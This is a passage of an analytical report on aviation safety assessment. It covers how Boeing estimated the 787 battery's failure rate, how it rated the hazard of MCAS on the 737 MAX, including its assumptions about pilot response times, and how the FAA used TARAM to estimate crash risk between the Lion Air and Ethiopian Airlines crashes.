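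A higher failure rate was a more likely explanation. Suppose an engineer had been 99% sure of Boeing's rate before the events and gave a 1% chance to a rate of one event per 100,000 hours. The higher rate gives about a 10% chance of two or more events, roughly 7,000 times the chance under Boeing's rate. After the second event, the engineer should consider the higher rate about 70 times as likely as Boeing's. Only an engineer who had been nearly certain of Boeing's rate beforehand could still believe it, and a clean record from industrial cells could not justify that certainty.

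The observed rate was one event in about 26,000 hours, almost 400 times the prediction. Two events give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 210,000 hours. But even the lowest rate in that range is nearly 50 times the rate Boeing predicted.

The two events may also have had a common cause, such as cold weather, which would make it less surprising that they happened so close together. But Boeing's estimate did not include any such cause, so this would explain why the model was wrong rather than excuse it.

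### What the investigators faulted

The NTSB concluded that the Boston fire began with a short circuit in one of two neighbouring cells. It found that GS Yuasa's manufacturing process could leave wrinkles or debris inside cells, which might cause short circuits. France's accident investigators objected that nobody had found debris in the burned battery, and asked the NTSB to state that the root cause was unknown. The short circuit may therefore have been a random failure, but the battery's inability to stop it from spreading was a design flaw.

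The NTSB held Boeing responsible for failing to design for the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for failing to notice. It said that estimating a failure rate from similar parts was consistent with industry practice when manufacture and stresses are similar. But it faulted Boeing for not showing that the two uses were similar, and for not stating and justifying its assumption that runaway would not spread. The draft FAA guidance that Boeing said it had followed called for analysts to identify and justify their assumptions, and advised extra caution in the analysis or the design where they could not fully justify a critical one.

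FAA engineers and Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA reviewed the assessment but did not find the problem. They should have found it through the special condition on uncontrolled heating, but no certification document linked that condition to the assumption about spreading or to a test of it. As a result, nobody required a test of the final battery with one cell in thermal runaway. The assumption does not appear in the available minutes of the monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA. The FAA's Seattle office also considered the battery a redundant system and therefore not critical, so the agency's process for choosing which suppliers to evaluate did not select GS Yuasa.

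In March 2014, a joint team from the FAA and Boeing reported that the 787 was soundly designed and met its intended safety level. That is hard to accept for the original battery, which had produced smoke hundreds of times more often than Boeing predicted. The NTSB recommended that the FAA train its engineers to check that manufacturers identify and justify their assumptions, and that the FAA consult independent experts on new technology. The NTSB also wanted manufacturers to test each battery design by forcing a cell into thermal runaway under the worst conditions, with the battery installed as it would be on the aircraft.

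### Containment without a new failure rate

In April 2013 the FAA approved a modified battery and ordered US airlines to install it before flying their 787s again. Boeing had reduced the electrical stress on the cells, put more insulation between them, and enclosed the battery in a sealed stainless-steel box with a duct to the outside of the aircraft. If the battery overheated, the pressure would burst a metal disc and the hot gas would escape through the duct. The special conditions had not required this much protection.

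The box could work even if nobody knew what caused the short circuits or how often they happened. If batteries vent 400 times as often as Boeing predicted, but the box contains all but one in every 400 ventings, smoke will enter the aircraft no more often than in the original prediction. Engineers can also test the box directly by making a battery overheat inside it.

In January 2014, a modified main battery failed on a parked Japan Airlines 787 at Narita. Preliminary information indicated that one cell had vented and the box had contained the liquid. The Japan Transport Safety Board counted three events in less than 250,000 flight hours, so the modified batteries had flown for less than about 200,000 hours. At Boeing's original rate, the chance of even one event in that time would be about 2%. One event cannot establish a new rate, but it suggests that cells were still failing more often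 than Boeing had first predicted.

All three aircraft were based in Tokyo, which had the coldest winters of any city where airlines based 787s, and all three events happened in January. UL found that the cells heated up much more when discharged below freezing. Both boards suspected that cold contributed, but neither could establish how the short circuits began.

In September 2014 the Japan Transport Safety Board was still asking the FAA to review the original failure rate. Containing a fire does not keep the battery working. The designers had not expected a switch inside the battery, which can disconnect the cells from the aircraft, to open after a cell vented, but the board had found that it could. The board wanted the FAA to consider the risk of losing all electrical power, which still depends on how often the battery fails.

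## How Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS

Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS depended on an assumption about pilots, much as its rating of the 787 battery had depended on the assumption that one failed cell would not set off the next. Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another MAX, crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on the two aircraft died. On both flights a sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had considered unwanted MCAS activation years earlier and rated it "major", two classes below catastrophic.

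### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is an older airliner design with larger engines. While designing it, Boeing found that the new engines and their casings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Certification rules also require the pilot's control column to take more force to pull as a turn gets tighter, and the new engines could weaken that effect.

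Boeing responded with some aerodynamic changes and MCAS, which acted on the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail. Pilots normally raise or lower the nose with the column, which moves hinged surfaces called elevators at the back of the stabilizer. To avoid having to keep pulling or pushing, they use switches on the control wheel to set the angle of the stabilizer itself, which is called trimming. MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down so that the pilot had to pull harder.

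The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version worked:

1. MCAS was active only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.
2. If the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold, which depended on speed, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down.
3. When the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.
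4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches. If the measured angle was still too high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not check it against the other. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, the third step never happened and MCAS could start again after each correction the pilots made. The false reading also triggered warnings, because the stall warning, airspeed and altitude systems used the same sensor.

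### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, where it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also behaved unacceptably when it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees there, about four times the original limit. The limit at high speed became 0.65 degrees.

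Boeing reassessed the hazard and left its rating unchanged. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash by KNKT, the Indonesian investigators, Boeing considered high speed the critical case, and the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer had hardly changed there. Boeing rated an unwanted movement to the full limit at low speed as minor.

The Indonesian report is inconsistent about whether anyone tested the full low-speed limit of 2.5 degrees in a simulator. One passage describes such a test, while another states that Boeing simulated only 0.6 degrees. In either case, Boeing's rating did not allow for repeated movements of 2.5 degrees, which a sensor stuck at a high reading could cause.

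### Why one sensor was enough

Boeing rated the severity of MCAS malfunctions differently depending on what the aircraft was doing. The rating for extreme manoeuvres is reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

| Malfunction | Boeing's class | Highest permitted rate per flight hour |
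|---|---|---|
| MCAS activates wrongly in normal flight | Major | about 1 in 100,000 |
| MCAS activates wrongly in an extreme manoeuvre, such as a steadily tightening turn | Hazardous | about 1 in 10 million |
| MCAS fails to activate | Minor | about 1 in 1,000 |

Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, so it was not required to analyse that hazard with a fault tree and did not do so. KNKT thinks more detailed analysis could have exposed the dependence on a single sensor. A fault tree would have shown this dependence because a false reading from one sensor would lead to the top event without passing through an AND gate.

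Finding that MCAS depended on a single sensor would not have forced Boeing to change the design. The FAA's rule against single failures covers only catastrophic outcomes, so a single failure with a major or hazardous outcome is acceptable if it is rare enough. Boeing would have had to remove the dependence only if somebody had also questioned the hazard rating.

The hazardous rating should have been a stricter test, because it permitted only one event in 10 million hours. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's safety assessment met this target partly by assuming that the aircraft spends only one-thousandth of its time in such extreme conditions:

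Pr(malfunction) × 0.001 ≤ 0.0000001, so Pr(malfunction) ≤ 0.0001.

MCAS could therefore malfunction once in 10,000 hours and still meet the target for a hazardous event, which made the limit for normal flight the stricter of the two. A sensor that gave a dangerously high reading once in 100,000 hours would meet both limits, but without the factor of 0.001 its failure rate would be 100 times the hazardous limit. The panel said that applying this factor was not standard practice. In its view, the FAA had published the figure of 1 in 1,000 to help manufacturers choose flight tests, not to calculate the probability of a failure.

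The panel also could not rule out that MCAS served as a system for identifying a stall. If it did, a design in which a single failure could activate it would have been unacceptable under FAA guidance.

The sensor also escaped attention for a procedural reason. The FAA certified the MAX as a modified 737, so its review concentrated on what had changed and what those changes affected. The sensors were the same as on the previous model, and adding MCAS did not affect how they worked. MCAS made a false reading more dangerous, but the review had no category for an old part that affected a new one.

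### Four seconds to respond

Boeing could rate the hazard as major only if pilots would deal with it. It told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions, based on FAA guidance:

1. Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counter it by using the controls normally, without a special procedure.
2. Countering it does not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by trimming.
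4. Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

The guidance also specified times. FAA instructions for test flights often allow one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to have turned this instruction for test pilots into an assumption about ordinary ones. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move

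4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome. If nobody intervened, MCAS would reach its full 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds.

The panel found no studies to support the FAA's pilot response times. The three-second figure goes back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots, unlike airline pilots on an ordinary flight, know which malfunction is coming and what to do about it. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer response times, even for events the pilots were expecting.

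Boeing's simulator tests made the problem easier to recognise than it would be in flight. Boeing moved the simulated stabilizer directly instead of feeding MCAS a false sensor reading. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavy. A bad sensor would also have set off the stick shaker, which rattles the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

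Boeing explained that it was testing how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. But the cause affects which other alerts the pilots receive. A shaking control column suggests that the aircraft is close to a stall and the pilot should lower the nose, when MCAS is already lowering it too far. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses.

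Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation and decided it was no worse than a single activation, because pilots would trim out each movement before the next. This made the third assumption critical. If MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees nose-down each time and the pilot trims back only 1.5, the stabilizer is 3 degrees out of position after three activations, although the pilot responded every time. If this continues, the pilot can no longer hold the nose up with the column.

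### The simulator test of 2012

Boeing had early evidence that a slow response could be disastrous. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of a US House committee, discusses the test. The test took place more than three years before Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, so that change cannot explain the result.

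One slow response in a simulator showed that the rating depended heavily on response time. If pilots took six or seven seconds longer than the assumed four, a major event could become catastrophic. This single test did not show how often airline pilots would be that slow, and Boeing would have needed evidence that such delays were extremely rare to argue that the risk was acceptable. If MCAS malfunctioned once in 100,000 hours, the limit for a major hazard, no more than 1 crew in 10,000 could be that slow to keep catastrophic events within their limit of one in a billion hours.

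Boeing had no accepted method for estimating how likely pilots were to respond too late. A joint study by the FAA and industry had reported in 2002 that there was no way to evaluate the probability of human error for a particular design. Boeing kept the hazard rating at "major" and assumed that pilots would respond in time.

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing recorded the details of its hazard analysis, including important assumptions, in internal coordination sheets. The FAA received only a summary, too late to influence the design. Its engineers could not have seen from that summary how much the hazard rating depended on pilots responding in time.

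They also had trouble finding out what MCAS did. Boeing had spread the description over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. When it extended MCAS to low speeds, it did not update the certification plans or some of the safety documents it submitted. Boeing may have briefed some FAA staff, but the panel concluded that the agency's technical staff would not have learned from the documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The panel thinks that if they had known, they would probably have asked for further analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

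### Three flights with a false reading

Three crews faced a false sensor reading and repeated MCAS activation. The first flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed.

| Flight | Left sensor compared with right | First MCAS movement | Did the crew switch off the electric trim? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 43, 28 October 2018 | about 21° higher | 10 seconds | Yes, after several activations | Landed safely |
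| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | about 20° higher | 10 seconds | No | Crashed, 189 killed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | about 59° higher | 9 seconds | Yes, but the aircraft was still out of trim | Crashed, 157 killed |

Before Lion Air 43 flew from Denpasar to Jakarta, an engineer replaced the left sensor with one that was misaligned. The stick shaker started just after take-off and continued for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. The captain, who knew about the new sensor, compared the two pilots' displays, decided that his own was wrong and handed control to the first officer. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was diving.

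After three automatic movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain turned off the electric trim with a pair of cutout switches. When he later turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

This successful recovery is still evidence against Boeing's rating. KNKT found that the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise and understand the problem, and stopped the movements only by using the cutout switches, which Boeing had considered available but not necessary. The crew also had a third pilot to help and knew that an engineer had just replaced the sensor.

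After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude problems but did not tell the engineer about the stick shaker or the cutout switches. The next crew took off without knowing that any of these signs was connected to a serious control problem.

On Lion Air 610, the captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, faster than Boeing had assumed. But he did not use his trim switches until that activation ended, after 10 seconds. On the second activation, he used them after 8 seconds.

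The crew then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain countered it repeatedly while the first officer looked for the right checklist. The captain handed over control without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little, and the force on the column reached 103 pounds. Certification rules allow at most 75 pounds, and only for a short time with the pilot using both hands.

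The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS, and their training had not covered it. KNKT also criticised the crew's coordination and the airline's maintenance, so Boeing's assumptions only partly explain the crash. However, good design should limit the harm that such mistakes cause.

On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the left angle-of-attack sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off. The captain first used electric trim about three seconds after the first MCAS movement ended, or 12 seconds after it began, and reversed only part of that movement. He fully countered the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first.

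The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data indicate they used them. This was the emergency procedure Boeing had assumed pilots would follow, and the FAA had reminded airlines of it after the first crash. But because the crew used the switches while the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, they had to keep pulling on the column. With the electric trim off, they could correct the stabilizer only by turning a wheel by hand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warns that this wheel is harder to turn at higher speeds and when the aircraft is further out of trim.

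The data show two brief uses of the electric trim about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the switches were back on. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down again.

On the two Lion Air flights, both crews pulled on the column within two or three seconds, about as quickly as Boeing had expected. Boeing was wrong to assume that pilots would then remove the remaining force completely by trimming, every time, while they worked out what was wrong. Using a longer reaction time in the analysis would not have fixed this, because the analysis would still have left out the cumulative effect of partial corrections.

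Two of these three flights ended in a crash. If only 1 crew in 10,000 lost control after such a malfunction, the chance of two or more losses in three flights would be about 1 in 33 million. The sample is tiny, and two of the flights used the same aircraft and sensor, but no reasonable adjustment for those limits could justify assuming that a crew would almost certainly respond correctly.

### Boeing's defence

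Boeing said it based its assumptions on FAA guidance and used them for all its aircraft. The NTSB agreed that the assumptions were consistent with the guidance. In one circular, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that pilots would act immediately to reduce heavy forces, so such forces would not last long. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the regulatory system was broken.

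This defence is fairly strong for the general assumption that pilots respond within a few seconds. The FAA had published that assumption, other evaluations relied on it, and nobody had offered manufacturers a better method.

Boeing had a much weaker case for applying to MCAS the assumption that crews would respond correctly in the way it did. FAA guidance let manufacturers make this assumption partly on the condition that they had designed the controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. The regulation also required their analysis to consider the warnings the crew would receive, so Boeing's analysis of a sensor failure needed to include the alerts that the failure would cause.

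Boeing also chose the more favourable trim rate in another test. The rules require an aircraft to remain controllable after its trim system has moved the stabilizer for three seconds at the normal rate. Boeing used the pilots' electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees a second, which moves the stabilizer 0.6 degrees. At the MCAS rate of 0.27 degrees a second, it would have moved 0.81 degrees, about a third more. The Joint Authorities Technical Review questioned Boeing's choice because a failure could move the stabilizer at the faster rate.

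The guidance also did not require Boeing to disregard its own evidence. The 2012 test gave Boeing a specific reason to doubt that four seconds was a safe assumption for MCAS, even if it was acceptable for other systems.

### Changes to the rules since 2019

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to redo its MAX assessments to account for every alert that a failure could cause, and other manufacturers to do the same for their aircraft. It also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and to require displays that help crews see which action is most urgent. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, said in the NTSB's announcement that there was a gap between the certification assumptions and what the crews had experienced.

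Boeing had to change MCAS before the MAX could return to service. In a summary of that work, the FAA (2021) listed the dependence on a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues.

The FAA took longer to reform its general rule on system safety. In 2001 an advisory group had recommended changes, and in 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review complained that manufacturers could still use "geriatric guidance". The FAA published the new rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), on 27 August 2024, and it came into force on 26 September, according to the WTO's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The rule standardises the criteria for safety assessments across aircraft systems, including flight controls. AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024) reports that manufacturers applying for type certification must follow it.

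Even under the new guidance, a manufacturer that wrongly assumes pilots will respond quickly could rate a hazard as major and avoid the detailed analysis. Preventing this requires better evidence about how quickly pilots respond.

In April 2024 the FAA also issued *Safety Management Systems* (2024), based partly on recommendations from the NTSB and the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The rule requires aviation organisations, including aircraft manufacturers, to have a structured process to identify hazards and manage their risks. Such a process could give engineers a formal way to raise a result like the one in 2012, although it does not specify how to rate that result.

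Broderick reports in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA planned more specific changes for the end of 2025: new guidance on pilot reaction times, a revised rule for modified aircraft, and a process to ensure that FAA engineers know when a manufacturer changes a safety assessment. Each corresponds to a weakness in the certification of MCAS.

PolicyRisk (2025), summarising an FAA notice of December 2025, reports a further requirement specific to the MAX. Starting one year after the FAA approves the 737-10, the largest version of the MAX, every newly built MAX must have an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which adds a calculated value to the sensor readings, and a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalent features.

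## The FAA's risk estimate between the two 737 MAX crashes

Five weeks after Lion Air flight 610 crashed, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX would have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet unless Boeing changed MCAS. This estimate was alarming, unlike NASA's reassuring 1 in 100,000 for the shuttle and Boeing's 1 in 10 million for the 787 battery. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed 14 weeks after the estimate.

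### How TARAM calculates risk

The FAA's engineers made the estimate with the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which they use when a defect is found in airliners already in service. According to the National Academies, the results help the FAA decide whether to require a correction, and then which one to choose and how urgently to pursue it. The calculation below follows a draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*.

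Engineers start with the fault and work towards the accident it might cause. In an invented example, 500 aircraft have a valve that sometimes sticks:

1. Each aircraft will fly 3,000 hours a year for another 20 years, so the fleet's exposure is 30 million flight hours.
2. The valve sticks once in a million flight hours, so engineers expect it to stick 30 times.
3. One stuck valve in 1,000 leads to a crash. Multiplying 30 by this conditional probability gives 0.03 crashes.
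4. A crash kills 80% of the 150 people on board, or 120 people, so the expected number of deaths is 3.6.

In general,

fleet risk = failure rate × exposure × conditional probability of an accident × deaths per accident.

The FAA can also count accidents instead of deaths, weighting each accident by the share of occupants it kills. The valve's fleet risk is then 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the FAA must at least issue an airworthiness directive, an order to correct an unsafe condition, when this risk exceeds 0.02, so the valve would just qualify.

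Fleet risk grows with the number of aircraft and the years they fly, so a large fleet can have a high total risk even if each flight is fairly safe. Engineers therefore also calculate the risk to one person per flight hour, which is 8 in 10 billion for the valve.

Other TARAM values cover shorter periods. Engineers estimate the fleet risk over the next 90 days to help set priorities. They also estimate the risk while a correction is under way, and how many days it would take to reach the risk limit for that period. The lifetime total helps the FAA decide whether a defect needs fixing, while the short-term values matter more in deciding whether the aircraft can keep flying in the meantime.

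The FAA can also declare a condition unsafe without calculating its risk. The National Academies describe a list of criteria used by the FAA's Seattle office, under which a condition is unsafe if a foreseeable single failure could cause a catastrophe, whatever result TARAM gives. A false reading from one sensor had set off MCAS on the Lion Air flight, so the FAA needed a probability mainly to judge how long a design change could wait, rather than whether Boeing had to make one.

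### Fifteen crashes over the life of the fleet

The FAA completed its analysis on 3 December 2018. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and no change to MCAS. The estimate of about 15 crashes also took into account the emergency instructions the FAA had issued to pilots in November, so it was for crews who had already received a warning.

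The Columbian gives the exact results as 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths, or about 190 deaths per crash. The FAA assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board and five people on the ground for every hundred in the aircraft. The predicted number of crashes was 770 times the threshold of 0.02.

Accounts differ on how long the FAA expected the fleet to fly. The House committee gives 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45. The calculations in this section use 30 years. Using 45 would lower the estimated annual risk by a third.

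Peter DeFazio, chair of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, said in his opening statement at a December 2019 hearing that the estimate did not meet the FAA's own standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The statement is in the committee's hearing record, *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the estimated 15.4 crashes would be about one in 28 million hours, or 36 times the permitted rate.

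The FAA's draft handbook tells engineers not to use TARAM to judge whether an earlier certification was valid. The agency reviewed its certification of MCAS separately, and in a February 2019 draft its staff reported finding no breach of the regulations by Boeing.

DeFazio also said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents, according to Marco News. The MAX estimate covered a very large fleet of 4,800 aircraft, which makes the comparison less informative. If two defects are equally dangerous per flight, the one in the larger fleet will cause more crashes.

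### The assumption about crews

The FAA assumed that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated wrongly. DeFazio told the hearing that the other 99 would have had to follow the FAA's instructions within 10 seconds, amid a "cacophony of alarms and alerts". The FAA declined to discuss the analysis with the National Academies, so it is unclear how its engineers chose the 1-in-100 figure.

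Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how he had chosen such a figure for a different defect. He asked several FAA pilots how likely a crew was to respond wrongly, and their answers varied hugely. Drawing on his 35 years of experience with flight controls, he settled on an average of 1 in 100. He said TARAM "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

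TARAM's formula includes the chance of crew failure in the conditional probability, so the whole result is multiplied by that chance. If every crew that failed to respond crashed, and no other crew did, the FAA must have expected about 1,540 wrong activations to get 15.4 crashes. That is one activation per aircraft every 94 years of flying.

This activation rate fits what happened. The MAX entered passenger service in May 2017. If deliveries rose steadily, the fleet had accumulated roughly 290 aircraft-years by the day of the second crash. At the FAA's rate, that would produce about three erroneous activations, and three flights had one. The FAA may have based its rate partly on the flights before December, which would make the agreement less impressive. Still, nothing in the record suggests that the FAA badly misjudged how often MCAS would activate wrongly.

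The assumption about crews fits much worse, since two of those three flights crashed. The Lion Air crash is not a fair test because it prompted the FAA's analysis. The Ethiopian Airlines flight came afterwards, and its crew had the FAA's warning. If only 1 crew in 100 failed, the next activation had a 1% chance of causing a crash.

But one loss is very little evidence, because at 95% confidence it rules out only crew failure rates below 5%.

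### The risk before the software fix

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described the FAA's estimate as one fatal accident roughly every two years. That rate is the average for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. In March 2019 the fleet had 387, which at the same risk per aircraft would have one fatal accident about every 24 years.

The FAA expected Boeing to have a software fix by July 2019, so the decision to keep flying depended on the risk over about eight months. The lifetime estimate gives a rough idea of that risk. Deliveries were continuing, so suppose that an average of 400 aircraft flew during those months, for a total of 267 aircraft-years. The life of the whole fleet was 4,800 × 30 = 144,000 aircraft-years, so the expected number of crashes before the fix was

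15.4 × 267 ÷ 144,000 ≈ 0.029.

The table shows how this changes with the share of crews who fail to respond.

| Crews that fail to respond | Crashes over the life of the fleet | Expected crashes before the fix | Chance of at least one crash before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 0.029 | 3% |
| 10% | 154 | 0.29 | 25% |
| 50% | 770 | 1.4 | 76% |

No regulator would let an aircraft type keep flying through 154 crashes, so the larger lifetime figures are useful only for comparison. The last column is more relevant to the decision the FAA faced.

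The FAA's decision is at least understandable on its assumption. With two-hour flights, MCAS would have destroyed an aircraft about once in 14 million flights. According to INFORMS (2019), an operations research society, air passengers' worldwide risk of death from all causes was about 1 in 7.9 million between 2008 and 2017. MCAS would have increased that risk by roughly half, which a regulator might tolerate for a few months. If 10% of crews failed, however, MCAS alone would have been more than five times as dangerous as all other causes combined.

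The MAX's actual record was even worse. INFORMS put the risk of death for its passengers by March 2019 at about 1 in 300,000, more than 25 times the worldwide figure. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* reports a somewhat lower rate of about two catastrophic accidents per million flights, based on unofficial data. The previous 737 model had one fatal crash per 10 million flights.

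Two crashes are too few to estimate a crash rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from an eighth of the observed rate to 3.6 times that rate. But even an eighth of the rate INFORMS calculated would make the MAX about three times as dangerous as the average airliner.

### A directive to pilots instead of a grounding

The FAA had issued its emergency airworthiness directive on 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash and a day after Boeing sent airlines a similar bulletin. The directive warned that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the stabilizer push the nose down. It also required airlines to tell pilots about the recovery procedure, as the aviation news service FlightGlobal reported.

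The FAA named MCAS in a draft of the directive but removed the name from the final version. In written answers to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the agency said that pilots' manuals did not contain the name, so introducing it might cause confusion in an emergency. It wanted crews to recognise a runaway stabilizer, one that keeps moving when it shouldn't, and respond to it without trying to diagnose MCAS.

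This reasoning has some merit, because a crew with only seconds to act doesn't need to know which software is at fault. But the crew still has to recognise the problem. John Cox, a former 737 pilot who runs a safety consultancy, told the hearing that this was difficult because another automatic system also moves the 737's stabilizer in normal flight. A movement the pilots have not commanded therefore does not necessarily look like a malfunction. Cox said pilots needed training to expect a strong nose-down movement when they retracted the flaps with the stick shaker and other warnings active.

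Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for more information. Most MAX crews had not heard of the system before then. In January 2019 Boeing told the FAA that MCAS did not affect pilots' "knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety" and proposed training pilots with written material only. On 1 March, nine days before the second crash, the FAA agreed to evaluate this proposal but questioned whether reading alone would be enough.

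The directive came almost four weeks before the December analysis, so the analysis cannot have been the reason for it. According to the FAA's written answers, its staff presented the analysis to a review board in Seattle on 28 November, 12 December and 6 February. The earliest presentation must have used a preliminary version. The FAA told FlightGlobal that the board had used other TARAM results to support the directive. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, said the December analysis was meant to help determine how quickly the agency should require Boeing to fix MCAS.

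Boeing said the board had considered the directive and Boeing's guidance sufficient until the new software was ready. It added that its TARAM analysis was consistent with the FAA's conclusions. This agreement is reassuring only if Boeing estimated crew responses independently, because two analyses based on the same assumption that 1 crew in 100 would fail could easily agree and both be wrong.

DeFazio asked Dickson at the hearing whether the FAA should have grounded the MAX after the December analysis. Dickson replied that the agency had not known the root cause of the accident then. In its later written answers, the FAA said it had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. Investigators took another year to complete their report, so the FAA may well have been unsure about other contributing causes. But by December the FAA knew enough about MCAS to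 estimate how often it would cause crashes.

The FAA's better argument was that it had already taken action. It called TARAM one of several decision-making tools and said it would never accept a risk of more accidents without acting immediately. The directive was an interim step, and work on a permanent change to MCAS had begun before December. On 27 November, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the changes might take about six weeks.

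In an interview with the committee's staff, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's associate administrator for aviation safety, defended the decision to rely on pilots. "Pilots are part of the system," he said, "and we rely on the pilots to do certain things." Every airliner depends on its pilots to some extent, but whether this one was safe enough to fly depended on how often they would respond correctly. The FAA has given no evidence for its figure of 99%.

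### What the committee objected to

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accused the FAA and Boeing of gambling with public safety. It considered the 99% figure a gross overestimate, given a Boeing test pilot's slow response in 2012. But the FAA may not have known about that test, since Boeing could find no record of sharing the result with the agency.

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, which increased the fleet by about 60%, to 387. Because exposure is a multiplier in TARAM, the risk of a crash in any given month grew by the same proportion. The FAA could have halted deliveries until the new software was ready while letting airlines keep flying the aircraft they had. That would have limited the exposure, but it would not have protected passengers on aircraft already in service.

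The committee could not establish which senior FAA officials knew about the estimate before the second crash. DeFazio asked for a list of everyone who had received the analysis or a summary of it, with dates. The FAA replied that the committee's staff had already interviewed the people who prepared the analysis. Bahrami, the agency's top safety official, said he knew the TARAM process but not the details of this analysis.

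On 14 February 2019 Bahrami briefed DeFazio and Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee. The FAA officials described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off", which is hard to reconcile with the December estimate. If the FAA expected about 1,540 wrong activations over the life of the fleet, a fleet of 350 aircraft would have one roughly every three months, and the crash could be a one-off only if almost every crew responded correctly.

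The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, three days after the second crash. It told FlightGlobal that another TARAM analysis, completed the day before, had supported the decision. As with the 787, US regulators grounded the aircraft only after the problem had occurred twice.

### The National Academies' evaluation

In 2020 Congress required an independent review of TARAM. Tarek Milleron, whose niece died in the Ethiopian Airlines crash, had pushed for the review, and the National Academies published it in 2022. The FAA would not discuss the MAX analysis with the reviewers, so they evaluated the method in general, but several of the weaknesses they found apply directly to the December estimate.

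The National Academies found that TARAM had no mechanism for properly assessing how reliably pilots, cabin crew and maintenance workers perform the tasks on which safety depends. Nuclear regulators and NASA use human reliability analysis for this purpose:

1. Analysts divide the response to an emergency into small tasks.
2. They examine the circumstances and how a person might fail at each task.
3. They give each task a basic error probability, often from simulator data.
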